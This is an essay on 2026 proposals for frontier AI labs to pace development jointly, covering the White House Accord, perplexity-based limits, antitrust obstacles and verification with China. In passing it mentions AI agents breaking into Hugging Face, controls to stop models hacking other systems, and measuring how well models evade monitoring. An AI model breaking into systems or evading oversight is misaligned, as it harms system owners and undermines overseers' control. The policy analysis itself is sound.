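| Dario Amodei's three-step plan, September 2026 | Anthropic, and OpenAI on the first step | Evaluators inside each lab | None yet | Still to be agreed |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Outside auditors | None | None |
| OpenAI's proposal for common limits, November 2026 | No other lab yet | Published measurements | None | A score for prediction and other measures |

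### The letter that nobody obeyed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who founded xAI the same year, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that this was because no lab could trust the others to follow.

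The letter met almost none of the conditions. It called for a verifiable pause but did not explain how to verify one, and there was no agreed way to measure whether a model was more powerful than GPT-4.

Mistrust may not have been the only reason the letter failed. If other lab leaders shared Amodei's view that models were still too weak to justify a pause, they would have ignored the letter even if they had trusted one another completely.

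### Asking for brakes

Three years later, on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

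The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. A count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* suggests that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google, including DeepMind. Musk's company was notably absent.

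Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the statement was too soft. He said that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it immediately. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which could refer to break-ins like the one at Hugging Face or to machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because it let people with different fears sign the same text.

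The ambiguity helped the organisers get signatures, but it left the hardest condition to be settled later. The signatories agreed that they may one day need to slow down, but not on what would show that the time had come. Signing also required little of them, so we cannot tell from the list how many would support a slowdown that delayed their own product.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of capabilities now but not halt training.

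1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the employee-like access that Anthropic has promised them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

On the same day, Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk also responded favourably.

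Evaluators inside the labs would make it harder to race in secret, the danger that Fudenberg and Koh identified. In an early trial in October, the evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

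That is a sensible reason, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down. It also means OpenAI can read METR's verdict on Anthropic but cannot check it. The arrangement can still work if every lab trusts the evaluator's reports on whether the other labs have slowed down.

The plan has no penalties yet. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can severely punish banks. METR can publish its findings but cannot fine anyone.

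Amodei now wants laws as well. His second essay, published on 30 November, proposes principles for them, including compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over AI research completely, as Mowshowitz (2026) outlines in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The US government shows little sign of passing such a law soon. Two days after Amodei's first essay, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that President Trump had dismissed the idea, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins.

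### Is it legal to slow down together?

Amodei's second step may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification, because these nearly always hurt customers. Courts might treat a joint pause this way, since it is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

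Felstead compares three versions of a scheme in which labs pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

- If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement, so the legal risk is small.
- If the labs sign a contract to pause together, the risk is high.
- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them when to pause, the risk lies in between. A court might still notice that one firm's failed test stops another firm's product.

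Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an illegal agreement exists. The law therefore discourages the features that Ostrom found in successful groups. It also does not meet her condition that governments leave the group free to make its own rules.

A court might not accept safety as a defense. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the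 loss.

The first lawsuit, filed nine days after Amodei's essay, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs will need more than the chief executives' public support for one another, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that companies do not break the law against such agreements merely by behaving in the same way. Still, a lab's lawyers can now cite an actual lawsuit when they advise against meeting with competitors.

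Congress could remove the antitrust problem by ordering every frontier developer to stop at a certain point, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Competition authorities could help a little by publishing guidance on safety agreements. Amodei has asked for a waiver.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, argues that AI companies can slow down whenever they like and should stop asking for favours in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would rely on product liability to make them careful.

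Sacks is right that no company needs permission to slow down alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown. But the labs are asking for permission to slow down together, which they need if they are in a stag hunt, where each would hold back only if the others did too. Product liability would also do little to prevent a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

### The White House Accord

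On 29 September the government offered the companies something much milder than a speed limit. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls:

- systems that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it from breaking into other computers
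- an internal team that checks whether those systems work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled.

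The accord's greatest strength is that it has few parties, just five companies at or near the American frontier and their main chip supplier. The audits could also make each company's conduct easier to observe, although each company chooses its own auditor and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring the findings.

Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because it changes neither the contest to be first nor the externality. It might still reduce the risk by making each AI system safer. Compulsory safety spending has this effect in his model, even though the labs speed up.

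The accord's regular meetings may be its most useful part. They give rivals a place to discuss standards with the government's approval, which may reassure their lawyers. Altman has already cited the accord in support of a proposal that, unlike the accord, includes a limit.

### A number to stop at

Pachocki made that proposal. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he published OpenAI's measurements of its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that typically gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which in this case is 0.69. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

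Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, and expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well by then. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning.

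Of the five attempts, this one comes closest to a limit that everyone could recognise. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, players stopped at a threshold because crossing it risked disaster. But a lab that went from 0.70 to 0.67 might find that nothing bad happened, so a limit the labs choose themselves needs a penalty to support it.

The same loss can also mean different things at different labs. Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one quarter. One treats the word as a single token, with a loss of 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, so its average loss per token is 0.69. They predict equally well, but the second seems far closer to the limit. Measuring loss per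 character would solve this if the labs agreed to do it.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it he published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but he thought the loss alone would make a poor limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets out his three objections.

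1. The loss measures only pretraining and misses what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on the loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
2. A lab could make its loss look worse without making its model less capable.
3. A limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

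Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an example of how a developer could cheat on such a limit. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

They worry more that researchers would go on discovering better ways to train models while the labs waited, and that a lab that left the agreement could then use all those discoveries at once. A spy could also steal the discoveries. They still support the proposal, because it would gain some time and the labs could improve the rule later.

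The history of nuclear testing supports both Kaplan's objection and their hope. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections. The superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. But the ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, and later treaties limited underground tests too. The Montreal Protocol also began with a limit that was too weak.

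Alongside the loss, Kaplan would track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but it would be harder for different labs to measure them in the same way. Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and "who adjudicates". Pachocki's proposal roughly specifies the first two, but neither he nor Kaplan has yet persuaded the labs to accept an adjudicator.

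### What about China?

All five attempts began in the United States or Europe, and no Chinese lab has joined the accord. How much this matters depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei wants an extra year or two. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the research would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He therefore favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate an international deal (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland, 2026). Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

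Unless China slows down too, the democracies can delay AI development by no more than their lead if they want to stay ahead. That may be less than even the one to two years Amodei wants. With a lead of four months, like the one OpenAI's first reasoning model had over DeepSeek, they could gain only four months by slowing down without China.

The real figure may be higher, because Chinese developers would have less to copy if American labs released less. American restrictions on chip exports may also slow China down, but they make China less likely to trust an American proposal.

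China's government has said it wants international rules on AI. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in 2025, but neither would limit how capable AI may become. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue that Scott Bessent announced in November 2026 goes further, because learning about each other's accidents may help the two governments reach a shared view of the danger. But neither government could yet verify that the other had kept a promise to slow down.

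Satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War. Today's satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A treaty would therefore need inspectors, or chips that report how their owners use them. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that work on verification should begin at the United Nations before the next big advance in AI, with help from people who have verified arms-control agreements between hostile countries. A United Nations process would give more countries a say, but if Olson's argument applies here, two governments could reach a deal more easily than 193.

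### Has anyone slowed down?

The published measurements do not show a slowdown. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the change might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits testing the models on only a small amount of text.

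Anthropic's figures also show acceleration. The company estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it expects its numbers would change if the labs coordinated.

These data are weak evidence of whether the promises made in September worked, because labs take months to plan and train a model, and most of the models in OpenAI's chart were probably under way before Amodei wrote his essay. The next year of measurements will be more informative. If the labs have begun to pace themselves, the curve should flatten without a compensating speedup in reinforcement learning.

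OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's decision on 30 November to pause new releases are the clearest acts of restraint since the accord. Each company acted alone, and as far as outsiders can tell, no two labs have yet slowed down because of a promise to each other.

### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Some critics are glad that joint restraint has not got far, because they suspect that the leading companies want to protect their position. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价* that Sacks describes the frontier as a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI, and says that neither should use safety to bargain for relief from competition law.

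Karpf (2026), who wants more regulation, distrusts the companies too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but he does not think the industry can restrain itself.

The suspicion is reasonable, but whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leading lab scores 100 on some measure of capability, a smaller rival scores 90, and both gain 10 points a month, so the rival is one month behind.

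- If nobody may go above 105, the leader has to stop after two weeks. The rival reaches 105 a month later, and the lead is gone.
- If nobody may gain more than 2 points a month, the rival stays 10 points behind, and it now needs five months to reach the leader's present level.

A ceiling like the one Pachocki proposed helps smaller competitors catch up, at least in principle, though the leader may be holding back better training methods until the ceiling rises. A limit on the rate of progress, which Amodei's second step includes, protects whoever is ahead. Amodei sees this as partly an advantage because he wants pacing to preserve the American lead over China. A rule could avoid protecting the leader by applying the rate limit only to labs at the frontier.

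Lawmakers could also spare small companies the cost of audits and evaluators if their models are far from the frontier, because those models add little to the danger.

A joint slowdown could concentrate power. A few chief executives would decide how fast a technology that affects everyone should advance. If governments decided instead, they could use the same controls to favour friendly companies or keep the best AI for themselves. Supporters of pacing reply that an unrestrained race may concentrate power even more, because the winner could have a technology that nobody else has. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wants democratic processes to set the pace, and says that companies must first tell the public much more about what they are training.

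Felstead supports safety agreements and would give AI labs a narrow exception to competition law rather than a general one, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. The exception could, for instance, let labs agree on when to stop training a dangerous model but still forbid them to discuss prices or divide up customers. A cartel would gain little from this exception if existing models stayed on sale and smaller companies remained free to catch up.
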